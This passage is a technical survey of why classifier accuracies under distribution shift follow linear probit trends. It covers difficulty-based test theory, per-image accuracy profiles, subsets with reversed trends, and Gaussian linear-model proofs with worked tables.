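
If one number describes each classifier, and accuracy rises with that number on both test sets, then the classifiers must fall on a single rising curve when accuracy on one set is plotted against accuracy on the other. If the assumptions about the examples are wrong, the curve may have a different shape, but the classifiers will still all lie on it.

The bend can be strong when the distribution of difficulty has two peaks. Suppose both test sets contain only easy examples, with difficulty 0, and hard examples, with difficulty 4. Easy examples make up 90% of the original set and 50% of the shifted one. A classifier with skill s correctly classifies a fraction Φ(s) of the easy examples and Φ(s − 4) of the hard ones.

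| Skill | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy | ID probit | Shifted probit | Probit slope from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 42.1% | 0.70 | −0.20 | |
| 2 | 88.2% | 50.0% | 1.18 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 91.5% | 57.9% | 1.37 | 0.20 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 95.0% | 75.0% | 1.64 | 0.67 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 98.4% | 92.1% | 2.15 | 1.41 | 1.46 |

The probit slope more than quadruples between the weaker and the stronger classifiers. At low skill, nearly all progress is on easy examples, and a percentage point gained on the original set brings only 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 points on the shifted one. Once classifiers get nearly all the easy examples right, further progress comes from the hard ones, which are five times as common after the shift, and the raw slope approaches 5. A researcher who tested only classifiers with skills from 1 to 2 would badly mispredict the accuracy of the best ones.

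Two peaks in the difficulty distribution have such a large effect only when they are this far apart. The formula depends on the distribution of τ + ε, and adding ε smooths the distribution of difficulties. If two kinds of example are equally common, and τ + ε is normally distributed with the same standard deviation for each, the combined distribution has a single peak unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart. Since ε alone has a standard deviation of 1, moderate peaks in the difficulty distribution leave the probit line almost straight.

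Examples can also differ in discrimination, so that the chance of a correct answer rises steeply with skill for some and slowly for others. Lawley conceded that there was no reason for questions to discriminate equally, but he thought that carefully constructed tests came close. *Some Latent Trait Models* gives evidence against this from five multiple-choice tests with 3,805 examinees. Within each test, the correlations between single questions and the total score had a standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.12, at least five times what sampling error would produce. Even without the top and bottom 5% of questions, the correlations ranged from about 0.31 to 0.67. Nobody chose the photographs in a benchmark for equal discrimination, so the assumption that they discriminate equally is probably even less accurate. The resulting bend in the line depends on how the mix of discriminations changes between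 the two test sets.

Guessing bends the line at low accuracy. Lord restricted his theory to questions that cannot be answered by luck, but *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025), which applies item response theory to classifiers, points out that a classifier may well be right by luck. Test theory usually handles this by adding a floor c, so that the chance of a correct answer is c + (1 − c)Φ(s − τ). Accuracy then has the same floor, and the relationship becomes linear again if we plot the probit of (accuracy − c)/(1 − c) on both axes. With ten classes and c = 0.1, this correction turns 85.6% into 84.0%, so it hardly affects the CIFAR-10 classifiers discussed here.

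### Violations that scatter the points

Under this model, two classifiers with the same ID accuracy must have the same skill, and therefore the same shifted accuracy apart from sampling error, whatever the difficulty distribution. Camelyon17 networks with equal ID accuracy vary widely in shifted accuracy, which rules out a single skill for that shift. The model also can't produce a falling trend, because u is a ratio of two positive numbers.

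Scatter appears when classifiers differ in how sharply they respond to difficulty. Give each classifier a sharpness k, so that its chance of a correct answer is Φ(k(s − τ)). The same derivation as before gives an accuracy of

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1/k²))

and each value of k has its own line. Under the uniform shift of the worked example, with σ = 1 and μ rising from 0 to 0.5, a classifier's probit falls by 0.5/√(1 + 1/k²). Take three classifiers with 76.0% ID accuracy, choosing the skill of each to match.

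| Sharpness k | Skill | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 76.0% | 68.6% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 76.0% | 63.8% |
| No limit | 0.71 | 76.0% | 58.2% |

The last classifier gets every example below its skill right and every other example wrong. It loses the most accuracy because it goes from always right to always wrong on each example whose difficulty rises above its skill. The blunt classifier already got some easy examples wrong and some hard ones right, so a change in difficulty affects it less. A tight line under a uniform shift therefore requires classifiers to have similar sharpness, or sharpness that varies regularly with skill. In the second case the points still form a curve, but its slope no longer measures a change in the spread of difficulty.

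A second kind of skill disrupts the relationship more. Suppose that the original examples require skill s, the shifted ones require a different skill t, and the difficulties are the same as in the worked example. Two classifiers both have s = 2, but the first has t = 2 and the second has t = 1. Both score 92.1% on the original set, but on the shifted set the first scores 85.6% and the second 63.8%, so shifted accuracy is not a function of original accuracy, linear or otherwise.

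In this extreme case, the ID probit is (s − μ₁)/√(σ₁² + 1) and the shifted probit is (t − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1). The probit plot is therefore a rescaled plot of t against s, and its R² is the squared correlation between the two skills across the tested classifiers. If t = αs + β for every classifier, the plot is an exact line with slope α√(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1), which is negative if α is. An R² of 0.99 thus shows that the two skills have a correlation of about 0.995 in that group of classifiers, but not that each classifier has only one skill. Reading the slope as a ratio of difficulty spreads also requires assuming that α is 1.

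Test designers avoid this problem by choosing their questions. To check his theory, Lord began with 80 mathematics questions and dropped half of them because pupils had apparently run out of time. He then cut the remaining 40 to 28, of which 25 were algebra, to keep other shared abilities out. Rasch was prepared to describe each person and each question by several numbers when the answers contradicted a single dimension. *SkillEval* (2026) similarly estimates several skills for each language model. On questions held out from the estimation, the correlation between a model's estimated skills and its accuracy on each skill averages 0.73. Some of that agreement could come from skills that are hard for every model, and only the part that differs between models would scatter the points on an accuracy plot.

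## Do real examples share one order of difficulty?

The model assumes that one number measures the difficulty of each example. If so, harder examples are harder for every classifier, and a more skilled classifier does better on every example. A straight line through whole-test-set accuracies is consistent with this assumption but doesn't establish it. Testing it requires measuring accuracy on smaller groups of images, ideally on single images.

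### Images that annotators pick less often

The selection-rate experiment of Recht and colleagues, described earlier, comes closest to manipulating difficulty directly. Across its three ImageNet test sets, average accuracy rose with the share of annotators who had marked the photographs as showing their class. At least ten annotators judged each photograph, in a grid of 48 candidates. Top-5 accuracy, which counts a classifier as right if the correct class is among its five best guesses, also rose. Compared with the original test set, it was 8.2 points lower on the least often marked set, 1.2 points lower on the middle one and 1.8 points higher on the most often marked.

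A measure that involves no classifier therefore ranks the three sets in the same order as the classifiers' average accuracy. The points also lie close to a line on each set, as expected if the rarely marked photographs are simply harder.

But the experiment compares averages over 10,000 images, and a set can be harder on average while still containing thousands of images on which better classifiers do worse. The experiment also doesn't show what makes the rarely marked images hard. Recht and colleagues suggest object size, colour filters and unusual poses as possible causes. In a small test on CIFAR-10, they found that the new images hardest for the classifiers did not significantly lower average human accuracy, so people and classifiers probably don't share the same order of difficulty.

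*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scores each image with a trained model instead of annotators. Its "confusion score" is based on the model's class probabilities. Shifted test sets have higher average scores, and error rates rise with the score, so the paper attributes much of the accuracy drop to a larger share of confusing images. This is consistent with a rise in average difficulty, but the score is less independent evidence than a selection rate, because it comes from the same kind of model whose errors it is meant to explain.

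### Accuracy on a single image

In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) made the comparison one image at a time. They trained the same kind of network many times and recorded how often the runs classified a given image correctly at each level of overall accuracy. They call the resulting curve the image's accuracy profile.

The difficulty model makes a precise prediction about these profiles. A classifier with overall accuracy p has skill μ + √(σ² + 1) · Φ⁻¹(p), so its chance of being right on an example of difficulty τ is

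Φ(√(σ² + 1) · Φ⁻¹(p) + μ − τ)

On probit axes, the profiles are parallel rising lines, with lower lines for harder examples. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, raising overall accuracy from 60% to 80% raises the chance of success from 64% to 88% on an example of difficulty 0, and from 5% to 21% on one of difficulty 2. Kaplun and colleagues prove that in this model no profile can fall and no two can cross. They also show that harder examples stay harder for every classifier in a more general version, where the chance of success can be any decreasing function of difficulty.

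For CIFAR-10 they used 50 training runs per architecture, each on a random 10,000 of the training images, and tested each network twice per pass through its data. For ImageNet they used ten runs for each of three architectures. So a better network in this experiment is mostly one that has been trained for longer.

To find profiles that fall, they added up all the declines in a profile as overall accuracy rises. If the declines total more than ten percentage points, the image counts as non-monotone. Every other image goes to the nearest of three templates: easy (always right), hard (always wrong) or compatible (right as often as the overall accuracy). Kaplun and colleagues report these shares, in percent:

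| Test set | Network | Non-monotone | Easy | Hard | Compatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 24.9 | 8.6 | 18.9 | 47.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | ResNet-50 | 24.9 | 5.3 | 30.4 | 39.4 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | ResNet-50 | 25.1 | 2.1 | 54.1 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 30.6 | 18.6 | 9.1 | 41.6 |

The shares of images counted as non-monotone are probably too high. The score adds up declines without subtracting rises, so random fluctuation can only increase it. With ten runs, a single network that changes its answer moves an image's raw accuracy by ten percentage points. A profile that dips and then recovers also counts as non-monotone. Some of these images also have wrong or ambiguous labels. In one photograph labelled "Dalmatian", only the better networks detect a football, which leads them to stop predicting "Dalmatian".

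A second experiment gives firmer evidence. Kaplun and colleagues started with the test images of CINIC-10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10, and kept only those that a fine-tuned CLIP model (a network pretrained on captioned images) classified correctly, to remove bad labels. They then scored the remaining images with several ResNet-18 networks and took the 100 most non-monotone images from each class. On these 1,000 images, called CIFAR-10-Neg, accuracy falls by about 20 points as CIFAR-10 accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. It also falls for DenseNet-121, which wasn't used to select the images, so the decline isn't just noise in the ResNet-18 scores. CINIC-10 as a whole, however, gave one of the tightest linear fits in Miller and colleagues' tests, with an R² of 0.991.

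This rules out the difficulty model as a description of every image, but Φ(s − τ) could still be the share of examples of difficulty τ that a classifier gets right. The derivation of the probit line uses only this share, and a group of images can follow a rising curve even if some of its members do not.

### Large subsets with a reversed trend

How large can a group be and still go the wrong way? Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups directly. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each one classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, looks for the subset of a chosen size S on which the correlation between in-distribution (ID) and shifted accuracy, both on the probit scale, is as low as possible. Checking every subset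 would take far too long, so OODSelect gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent on

correlation + λ · (S − sum of weights)²

where the second term keeps the subset near the required size.

The table shows the largest subset they report with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, for five shifts.

| Shifted test set | Examples | Subset | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
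|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments, toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, animals at a new camera trap | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |

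These subsets vary a lot in size between datasets. On PACS, where the shifted images are sketches of objects, the largest contains only 250 of 3,929 images.

A search for the lowest correlation will usually find a low one, even in noise, so it matters that Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlations on models not used in the search. They used 60% of the models to choose the subset, 20% to tune the method and 20% for the reported result. If the difficulty model held for every example, expected accuracy on any subset would rise with skill, so a subset whose trend was reversed only by chance would show a rising trend on new models. Models of similar design could still share quirks, so Salaudeen and colleagues also chose subsets using some architecture families and tested them on others. The correlations became weaker, but the conclusions held.

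A smaller sample alone does not reverse the trend, since random subsets of the X-rays keep a clear positive correlation unless they are very small. General difficulty would not reverse it either, since small subsets of the most misclassified examples have correlations near zero because almost every model fails on them.

Wrong labels are harder to rule out as a cause of the decline. In a two-class task, a classifier that gets better at predicting the true label gets worse at predicting the wrong one, so mislabelled examples have falling profiles. These examples need not be among the most misclassified, because weak models often predict the wrong label. Salaudeen and colleagues didn't filter labels the way Kaplun and colleagues did. It is unlikely that most of the 55,000 X-rays are mislabelled, but a mislabelled minority could contribute much of the decline.

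The Camelyon17 result for hospital 5 is weaker than its correlation of −0.62 suggests. The rank correlation on the same subset is +0.28, so better models still tend to rank higher. A few models with extreme accuracies probably cause the negative correlation. For the X-rays and the comments, both correlations are negative.

However, such examples are concentrated in these subsets because of how the subsets were selected. Nobody has shown that a new hospital or camera would supply mainly images from one of them, and it is hard to say what the images in each subset have in common. Among the X-rays, the recorded prevalence of one group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs rises only from 61% in the full set to 68% in the subset. Automatically generated descriptions of the photographs showed no consistent common feature. The published abstract by Salaudeen and colleagues says that the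 positive trend "can be" an artifact of aggregation, which fits the evidence better than the preprint's "is often".

### One ability or several

These reversals imply that classifiers differ in more than one ability. If each had a single skill, the advantage of one classifier over another, measured in probits, would be s₁ − s₂ on every example, because the difficulty cancels, and so it could not change sign between two groups of images. How much this affects the accuracy plot depends on whether a second ability varies among the classifiers tested.

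The order of difficulty seems to vary little among networks trained from scratch on the same data. Kaplun and colleagues compared the class probabilities that pairs of networks with equal overall accuracy assign to the same CIFAR-10 images. They measured the difference by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. The average distance was 0.09 between ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and 0.42 between ResNet-18 trained from scratch and ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The distance also reflects differences in confidence, so it overstates the disagreement about answers, but pretraining clearly matters far more than architecture. Pretraining also removes most of the falling profiles. With it, 87% of CIFAR-10 images are compatible with ResNet-18, and accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg rises with CIFAR-10 accuracy.

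More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, without training them on the datasets used in the tests. The models' accuracy on the OODSelect subsets rises with their accuracy on the original distribution. The correlation is weakest on VLCS, a collection of object photographs, at 0.62, and is 0.94 on the X-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that this does not show the models are robust, because both sets of images may be equally new to them, or equally familiar. But accuracy on the same images can rise with accuracy on the original distribution in one population of models and fall in another, so the images' place in an order of difficulty depends on what the models learned from.

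*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors that people and models made on distorted pictures. When the distortion was mild, two people were more consistent in which pictures they got wrong than a person and a model were. Whether convolutional networks or vision transformers (a newer type of network) made more human-like errors depended on how hard the distortion was for people. We would not expect this switch if people and all networks shared a single order of difficulty, though the evidence is indirect because the study measures similarity to humans and does not estimate abilities.

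### How mixed profiles average to a line

On the original test set, the profiles always average to a straight line, however strange the single curves are. Overall accuracy p is by definition the average accuracy over those images, so the average of their profiles at p is p itself, which is the diagonal of the plot. For a shifted test set, suppose that images fall into types, and that each type k has the same average profile hₖ on both sets. If its share changes from wₖ to wₖ′, then

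shifted accuracy = p + Σ (wₖ′ − wₖ) · hₖ(p)

Only types whose share changes can move the plot away from the diagonal. Between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the non-monotone share stays at 24.9%, so under this assumption the oddly behaved quarter of the images cancels out. The easy share falls by 3.3 points and the compatible share by 8.2, while the hard share grows. With the three templates as profiles, this gives

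shifted accuracy = p − 0.033 − 0.082p = 0.918p − 0.033

For VGG-19, which has 74.2% ID accuracy, the formula predicts 64.8% on the new images, and the true figure is 61.9%. For AlexNet, it predicts 48.6%, and the true figure is 44.0%. This rough calculation explains well over half of each drop, but its slope is 0.92, while the measured slope is 1.11. It also gives a straight line only because the templates are straight. Real profiles are curved, so their average is straight only if the curves offset one another.

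Increasing the share of images with falling profiles would flatten the line before reversing it. On CIFAR-10-Neg, accuracy falls by about one point for each point gained on CIFAR-10. If such images made up 10% of a test set and accuracy on the rest rose one for one, the overall slope would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The slope would reach zero only if they made up half of the set. A benchmark can therefore contain many images on which more accurate models do worse and still show a clear rising line.

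The line must also be tight. It will be if classifiers with equal ID accuracy have the same profiles on average, even if the images don't share an order of difficulty. Kaplun and colleagues compared ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 image by image on CIFAR-10.2 and found differences that were noticeable but much smaller than unrelated profiles would give. Such differences can largely cancel when averaged over images. If they had a standard deviation of ten percentage points and were independent across 2,000 images, the two overall accuracies would typically differ by only about 0.2 points. But differences don't cancel when they run in the same direction on many images. On CIFAR-10-Neg, for example, pretrained networks improve as their CIFAR-10 accuracy rises while networks trained from scratch get worse, so no single curve can fit both.

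## Linear classifiers on Gaussian data

The difficulty model relies on skills and difficulties that nobody observes directly. Miller and colleagues instead start with a distribution of inputs and a family of classifiers, and derive each classifier's accuracy from these. A distribution shift is then a change to the input distribution, so we can calculate which shifts preserve the linear trend. Miller and colleagues wanted the simplest distribution that shows the trend, and they don't claim that images follow it.

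### Two classes and a flat boundary

There are two equally common classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers, generated as

x = yμ + σε

where μ is a fixed vector and ε is a vector of d independent standard normal variables. The inputs therefore form two round clouds of equal size, one centred at μ and the other at −μ.

A linear classifier is a list of weights θ. It computes the weighted sum θᵀx = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d and predicts the sign of the result, so it is correct whenever y · θᵀx is positive. Since y² = 1,

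y · θᵀx = θᵀμ + σy · θᵀε

The first term on the right is a constant. The second is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The chance that the sum is positive is therefore

accuracy = Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖))

The probit of the accuracy is the expression in brackets, which equals ‖μ‖/σ times the cosine of the angle between θ and μ. The best classifier points along μ, and the probit of its accuracy is ‖μ‖/σ. A classifier perpendicular to μ has 50% accuracy.

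This probit corresponds to skill, but the inputs have no single order of difficulty. Suppose ‖μ‖/σ is 30. A classifier with 90% accuracy has a probit of 1.28, so its weight vector is at about 88 degrees to μ. Two such classifiers can depend on unrelated directions of noise, in which case their errors are nearly independent and both are wrong on only about 1% of inputs. A line derived from this model therefore doesn't require a shared order of difficulty, which real images seem to lack.

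### Exact lines when only the scale changes

Suppose the shift multiplies the class means by α and the noise by γ, so that μ′ = αμ and σ′ = γσ, with α and γ both positive. The shifted probit of any linear classifier is

z′ = θᵀ(αμ) / (γσ‖θ‖) = (α/γ) · z

where z is its in-distribution (ID) probit. The weights have dropped out, so every linear classifier, trained or not, lies exactly on a line with slope α/γ. With α/γ = 0.7, ID accuracies of 70%, 90% and 99% become 64.3%, 81.5% and 94.8%.

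The slope is the factor by which the shift changes the distance between the classes relative to the noise, so it doesn't depend on the classifier. Given labelled examples from both distributions, we could in principle estimate it before testing any model.

The linear relationship also holds when the noise isn't spherical. If the noise has covariance σ²Σ, where the matrix Σ describes its shape, the probit becomes θᵀμ / (σ√(θᵀΣθ)), and the slope is still α/γ. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, checked a case in which the noise variance doubles, so γ = √2 and the slope is 0.71. Classifiers trained by gradient descent fell on the line, as did artificial ones made by mixing the best possible weights with random weights. The paper is mainly about how often two such classifiers agree with each other, which follows a line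 only under further conditions.

### A random change in the class means

A pure change of scale is a very special shift. Miller and colleagues also let the class means move in a new direction:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ

Here β is a positive number and Δ is a vector of length 1 whose direction is random, with all directions equally likely. The added term moves the two class centres by equal amounts in opposite directions. It therefore gives the shifted data a new feature that separates the classes, and the training data contain no trace of it. The shifted probit is now

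z′ = (α/γ) · z + (β/(γσ)) · θᵀΔ/‖θ‖

The last term is the classifier's residual. Their Theorem 1 bounds its size. If θ is independent of Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|z′ − (α/γ) · z| ≤ (β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

The proof consists of showing that θ and Δ are nearly perpendicular. Let u = θ/‖θ‖, which has length 1, so uᵀΔ is the cosine of the angle between θ and Δ. All directions of Δ are equally likely, so we can rotate the axes until u lies along the first one without changing the distribution of Δ. Then uᵀΔ is Δ₁, the first coordinate of Δ. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and have equal averages, so the average of Δ₁² is 1/d. The typical size of uᵀΔ is therefore 1/√d, which is 0.1 for d = 100 and about 0.003 for d = 100,000.

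To turn this typical size into a guarantee, Miller and colleagues use a standard inequality for random points on a sphere:

P(|Δ₁| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/2)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives t = √(2 ln(2/δ) / d). Multiplying by β/(γσ) gives the bound in the theorem.

For example, with β = 0.5, σ = γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.004 probit units at d = 100,000. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy then has a shifted accuracy within about 0.1 percentage points of the 81.5% given by the line. At d = 100 the bound is 0.14, and a classifier with the same ID accuracy could have a shifted accuracy anywhere from 77.7% to 84.9%.

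The number of dimensions affects the bound only through σ√d, which is roughly the length of the noise vector. Miller and colleagues simulate data with d = 100,000 but set σ to about 0.032. The noise vector then has a length of about 10, as it does with σ = 1 and d = 100, so the bound is again 0.14. A high dimension therefore makes the line tight only if the total noise is large compared with the movement of the means.

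The theorem covers one classifier. Dividing δ among the N classifiers in a scatter plot makes the bound hold for all of them at once, with 2N/δ in place of 2/δ. The bound grows slowly with N because N appears inside a logarithm. In the 100,000-dimensional example, going from one classifier to a thousand raises it from 0.0043 to 0.0073.

The independence assumption holds for any procedure that turns training samples from D into a linear classifier, because the resulting weights are independent of Δ regardless of the amount of data, the regularisation or the optimiser. This matches the finding that such choices move image classifiers along the line but not off it. However, the theorem's probability is over a random choice of shift, while a real test set comes from one particular shift whose direction was not drawn at random. The theorem applies to that test set only if the direction is unrelated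 to what classifiers learn from the training data, which is hard to check in advance.

### The missing intercept

The line z′ = (α/γ) · z passes through the point where both accuracies are 50%, so it has no intercept. In the difficulty model, a change in average difficulty produces an intercept. Published fits can be used to check for one. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) fitted probit lines to the accuracies of neural networks, using 50 networks for ImageNet-V2 and at least 150 for each of the other shifts. CIFAR-10.1 is the new CIFAR-10 test set of Recht and colleagues. The last two columns compare the accuracy of random guessing with the shifted accuracy on the fitted line for a classifier that guesses at random on the original distribution.

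| Shifted test set | Slope | Intercept | R² | Guessing accuracy | Value on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | −0.216 | 0.999 | 10% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | −0.287 | 0.999 | 10% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | −0.228 | 0.995 | 10% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762 | −0.289 | 0.974 | 10% | 10.3% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 | −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| FMoW satellite images | 0.952 | −0.163 | 0.998 | 1.6% | 1.4% |
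| Camelyon17 tissue images | 0.373 | 0.046 | 0.263 | 50% | 51.8% |

All six close fits have a negative intercept. For a network with 75% accuracy on ImageNet, the slope alone would predict 73.8% on ImageNet-V2, while the full line predicts 62.9%. The intercept, which the Gaussian model leaves out, therefore accounts for almost all of the drop on ImageNet-V2.

The number of classes may account for some of this. In the two-class model, the line has to pass through the point for random guessing, which is (50%, 50%). With ten classes that point is (10%, 10%), and the four CIFAR-10 lines pass within 0.3 percentage points of it. A line with slope m that passes through the guessing point for C classes has the intercept

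(1 − m) · Φ⁻¹(1/C)

For the four CIFAR-10 shifts, in the order of the table, the formula gives intercepts of −0.20, −0.30, −0.21 and −0.31, all close to the fitted values. It is less accurate for the other two shifts with a close linear fit. It gives −0.17 for ImageNet-V2, where the fitted value is −0.31, and −0.10 for FMoW, where the fitted value is −0.16.

However, Theorem 1 covers only two classes, so this extension is speculative. If the fits include networks that are barely better than guessing, those networks would pull the line towards the guessing point whatever the cause of the trend. The line z′ = z − 0.45, fitted earlier to five fairly accurate CIFAR-10 classifiers, misses that point. But over the range of those classifiers, it differs from the fitted line for CIFAR-10.1 by at most about two percentage points, so accurate models alone can't determine where the line goes at lower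 accuracies.

Camelyon17 is the only two-class task in the table, and its intercept is close to zero, as the model predicts. But the fit is poor, with an R² of 0.263, so this is only weak evidence for the model.

### Shifts chosen to hurt a particular classifier

If the direction of the shift depends on the classifier, the proof fails at its first step, because θ and Δ no longer need to be nearly perpendicular. Suppose an adversary picks one classifier, with weights θ*, and sets

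Δ = c · θ*/‖θ*‖

for some number c between −1 and 1. The target's residual is then exactly βc/(γσ), with no factor of 1/√d to make it small.

Miller and colleagues simulated this with c = −0.03. In their setting β/(γσ) is 15.8, so the target loses an extra 0.47 probit units. A target with 90% ID accuracy has a shifted accuracy of 66.4% instead of 81.5%. This Δ is only 3% as long as the random one, but its effect on the target is nearly ten times the typical effect of a full-length random shift. Another classifier's residual is the target's multiplied by the cosine of the angle between their weights. Classifiers similar to the target therefore fall well below the line, while unrelated ones stay close to it.

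Adversarial perturbations of images are the best-known real case. Miller and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist one common type, which had 91% accuracy on ordinary images and about 65% on perturbed ones. Networks without such training had between 0% and 10% accuracy on perturbed images, although many do at least as well as the trained networks on ordinary ones. Training networks to resist attack didn't move them off the line on the reproduced CIFAR-10 test set, so the difference seems to come from how the perturbations are aimed.

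A harmful alignment can also arise without an adversary. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) studies linear classifiers that put weight on nuisance features, which play no part in the true labelling rule. It gives three conditions that together are sufficient to break the trend: the weights on these features are neither negligible nor unbounded, they point against the average shift, and the classifier's margins are small. The second condition violates the independence assumed in Theorem 1, under which the alignment is close to zero. Independence can also fail in a way that helps, for example when pretraining data contain information about Δ.

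### Noise that changes the shape of the covariance

The line can also fail when the shift has nothing to do with any classifier. Let the original noise have covariance Σ, and suppose the shift adds independent noise of variance s² to every input feature, which changes the covariance to Σ + s²I. The class means stay where they are. The two probits are

z = θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ) and z′ = θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ + s²‖θ‖²)

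Dividing one by the other gives

z′/z = 1 / √(1 + s²/v), where v = θᵀΣθ / ‖θ‖²

The number v is the average variance of the features the classifier uses, with each variance weighted by the square of the classifier's weight on that feature. When Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, v is the same for every classifier, and the classifiers still fall on one line. Otherwise v differs between classifiers, and each value of v has its own line.

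Miller and colleagues simulated data with 500 features, of which 490 have a variance of 1/2 and ten have a variance of 1/200. Ordinary training favours the ten low-variance features because their values vary so little within each class. Suppose the shift adds noise with a variance of 1/8. The next table compares four classifiers with 90% ID accuracy that rely on the low-variance features to different degrees.

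| Share of squared weight on quiet features | v | z′/z | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.500 | 0.89 | 87.4% |
| 50% | 0.253 | 0.82 | 85.3% |
| 90% | 0.055 | 0.55 | 76.0% |
| 100% | 0.005 | 0.20 | 59.9% |

The added noise raises the variance of a high-variance feature by 25% but multiplies the variance of a low-variance feature by 26. As a result, four classifiers with the same in-distribution accuracy differ by as much as 27 points in accuracy under the shift.

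This also changes the effect of regularisation. An ℓ2 penalty, which discourages a large ‖θ‖, limits how much a classifier can gain from putting very large weights on the quiet features. In the simulation, the models that did well under shift had a stronger ℓ2 penalty. An ℓ1 penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, did not have this benefit. On the image shifts with close linear fits, changing the amount of regularisation only moved models along the line.

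An exact line for all possible θ requires a constant ratio of variances, but a line through the classifiers we actually test requires only similar ratios. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (2022) applies this approach to a wider range of shifts. The errors of a linear model on Gaussian data depend on a few numbers, and the paper looks for conditions on training and on the shift that reduce these to one.

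### The test with CIFAR-10 noise

We can test the covariance analysis on real networks by adding noise to images. Adding independent noise of equal variance to every pixel should spoil the linear trend, because the covariance of natural images is far from isotropic. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so images vary much more in their broad patterns of light and dark than in fine detail. Noise with the same covariance as the images should preserve the trend, because it only multiplies the existing covariance by a constant.

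Miller and colleagues evaluated the same CIFAR-10 models on two kinds of noise of similar magnitude. The linear fit had an R² of 0.44 with independent pixel noise and 0.93 with noise that matched the covariance of the images.

This is the best evidence for the Gaussian model, because the model predicted which property of the noise would matter for networks that are neither linear nor trained on Gaussian data. But it is only one comparison, and the two kinds of noise look different, so networks may respond differently to them for reasons other than covariance. The spread of shifted accuracies may also differ between the two, which would affect R².

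The matched noise isn't an exact change of scale either. It copies the covariance of the whole dataset, which includes the differences between class means, whereas the theory needs the covariance within each class. In the two-class model the whole dataset has covariance Σ + μμᵀ. Adding noise with k times this covariance gives

z′ = z / √(1 + k + kz²)

The OOD probit depends on the classifier only through z, so all linear classifiers still fall on one curve, but the curve flattens at high accuracy. With k = 1, ID probits of 1 and 2 become 0.58 and 0.82, while exact rescaling would give 0.71 and 1.41. Curvature could therefore explain some of the remaining scatter around the straight line.

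A later experiment suggests that the covariance of the pixels may not be the relevant one. Baek and colleagues, in their theoretical paper, trained linear classifiers on a CLIP network's internal representations of CIFAR-10 images. The line through their accuracies had an R² of 0.93 on images with ordinary Gaussian noise and 0.99 on images with fog or motion blur. Within each class, the covariance of the representations had a different shape under Gaussian noise than under fog or motion blur, so at most one of these shapes can be a rescaled copy of the original. Accuracy still followed a line in all three cases, so the exact condition is evidently stricter than a good line requires. However, these classifiers all use the same pretrained representation, so they differ from one another much less than separately trained networks do.

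The theory also leaves much of the pattern across corruptions unexplained. For example, the accuracies of ordinary CIFAR-10 models closely follow a line under fog, but the Gaussian model doesn't explain why fog should act like a change of scale. Many corruptions give straighter trends for ImageNet models than for CIFAR-10 models, and Miller and colleagues leave this difference as an open question. They also acknowledge that their model can't predict which real shifts will produce a linear trend.

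### Nonlinear classifiers on the same line

The proof covers only linear classifiers, while the observed lines also include nearest neighbours, random forests and deep networks. Miller and colleagues therefore included two nonlinear methods in their simulation of Theorem 1. They set α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1, and trained each model on 30 to 100 examples. To get a range of accuracies, they gave each model only the first 50 to 3,000 of the 100,000 features. With 50 features, the best possible classifier has only about 76% accuracy.

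The linear models, logistic regression and ridge regression with different amounts of regularisation, followed the predicted line with slope 0.7. So did nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the closest training examples, and random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees. Miller and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't imply this result for the nonlinear models. They suggest that a similar analysis might apply if those models learn nearly flat boundaries in this setting.

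This is plausible for the nearest-neighbour rule because its boundary is made of flat pieces, each consisting of points equidistant from two training examples and perpendicular to the line between them. These lines depend only on the training data, so a random Δ is nearly perpendicular to each of them. This is only a heuristic, because the shift could still change which piece of the boundary an input is closest to.

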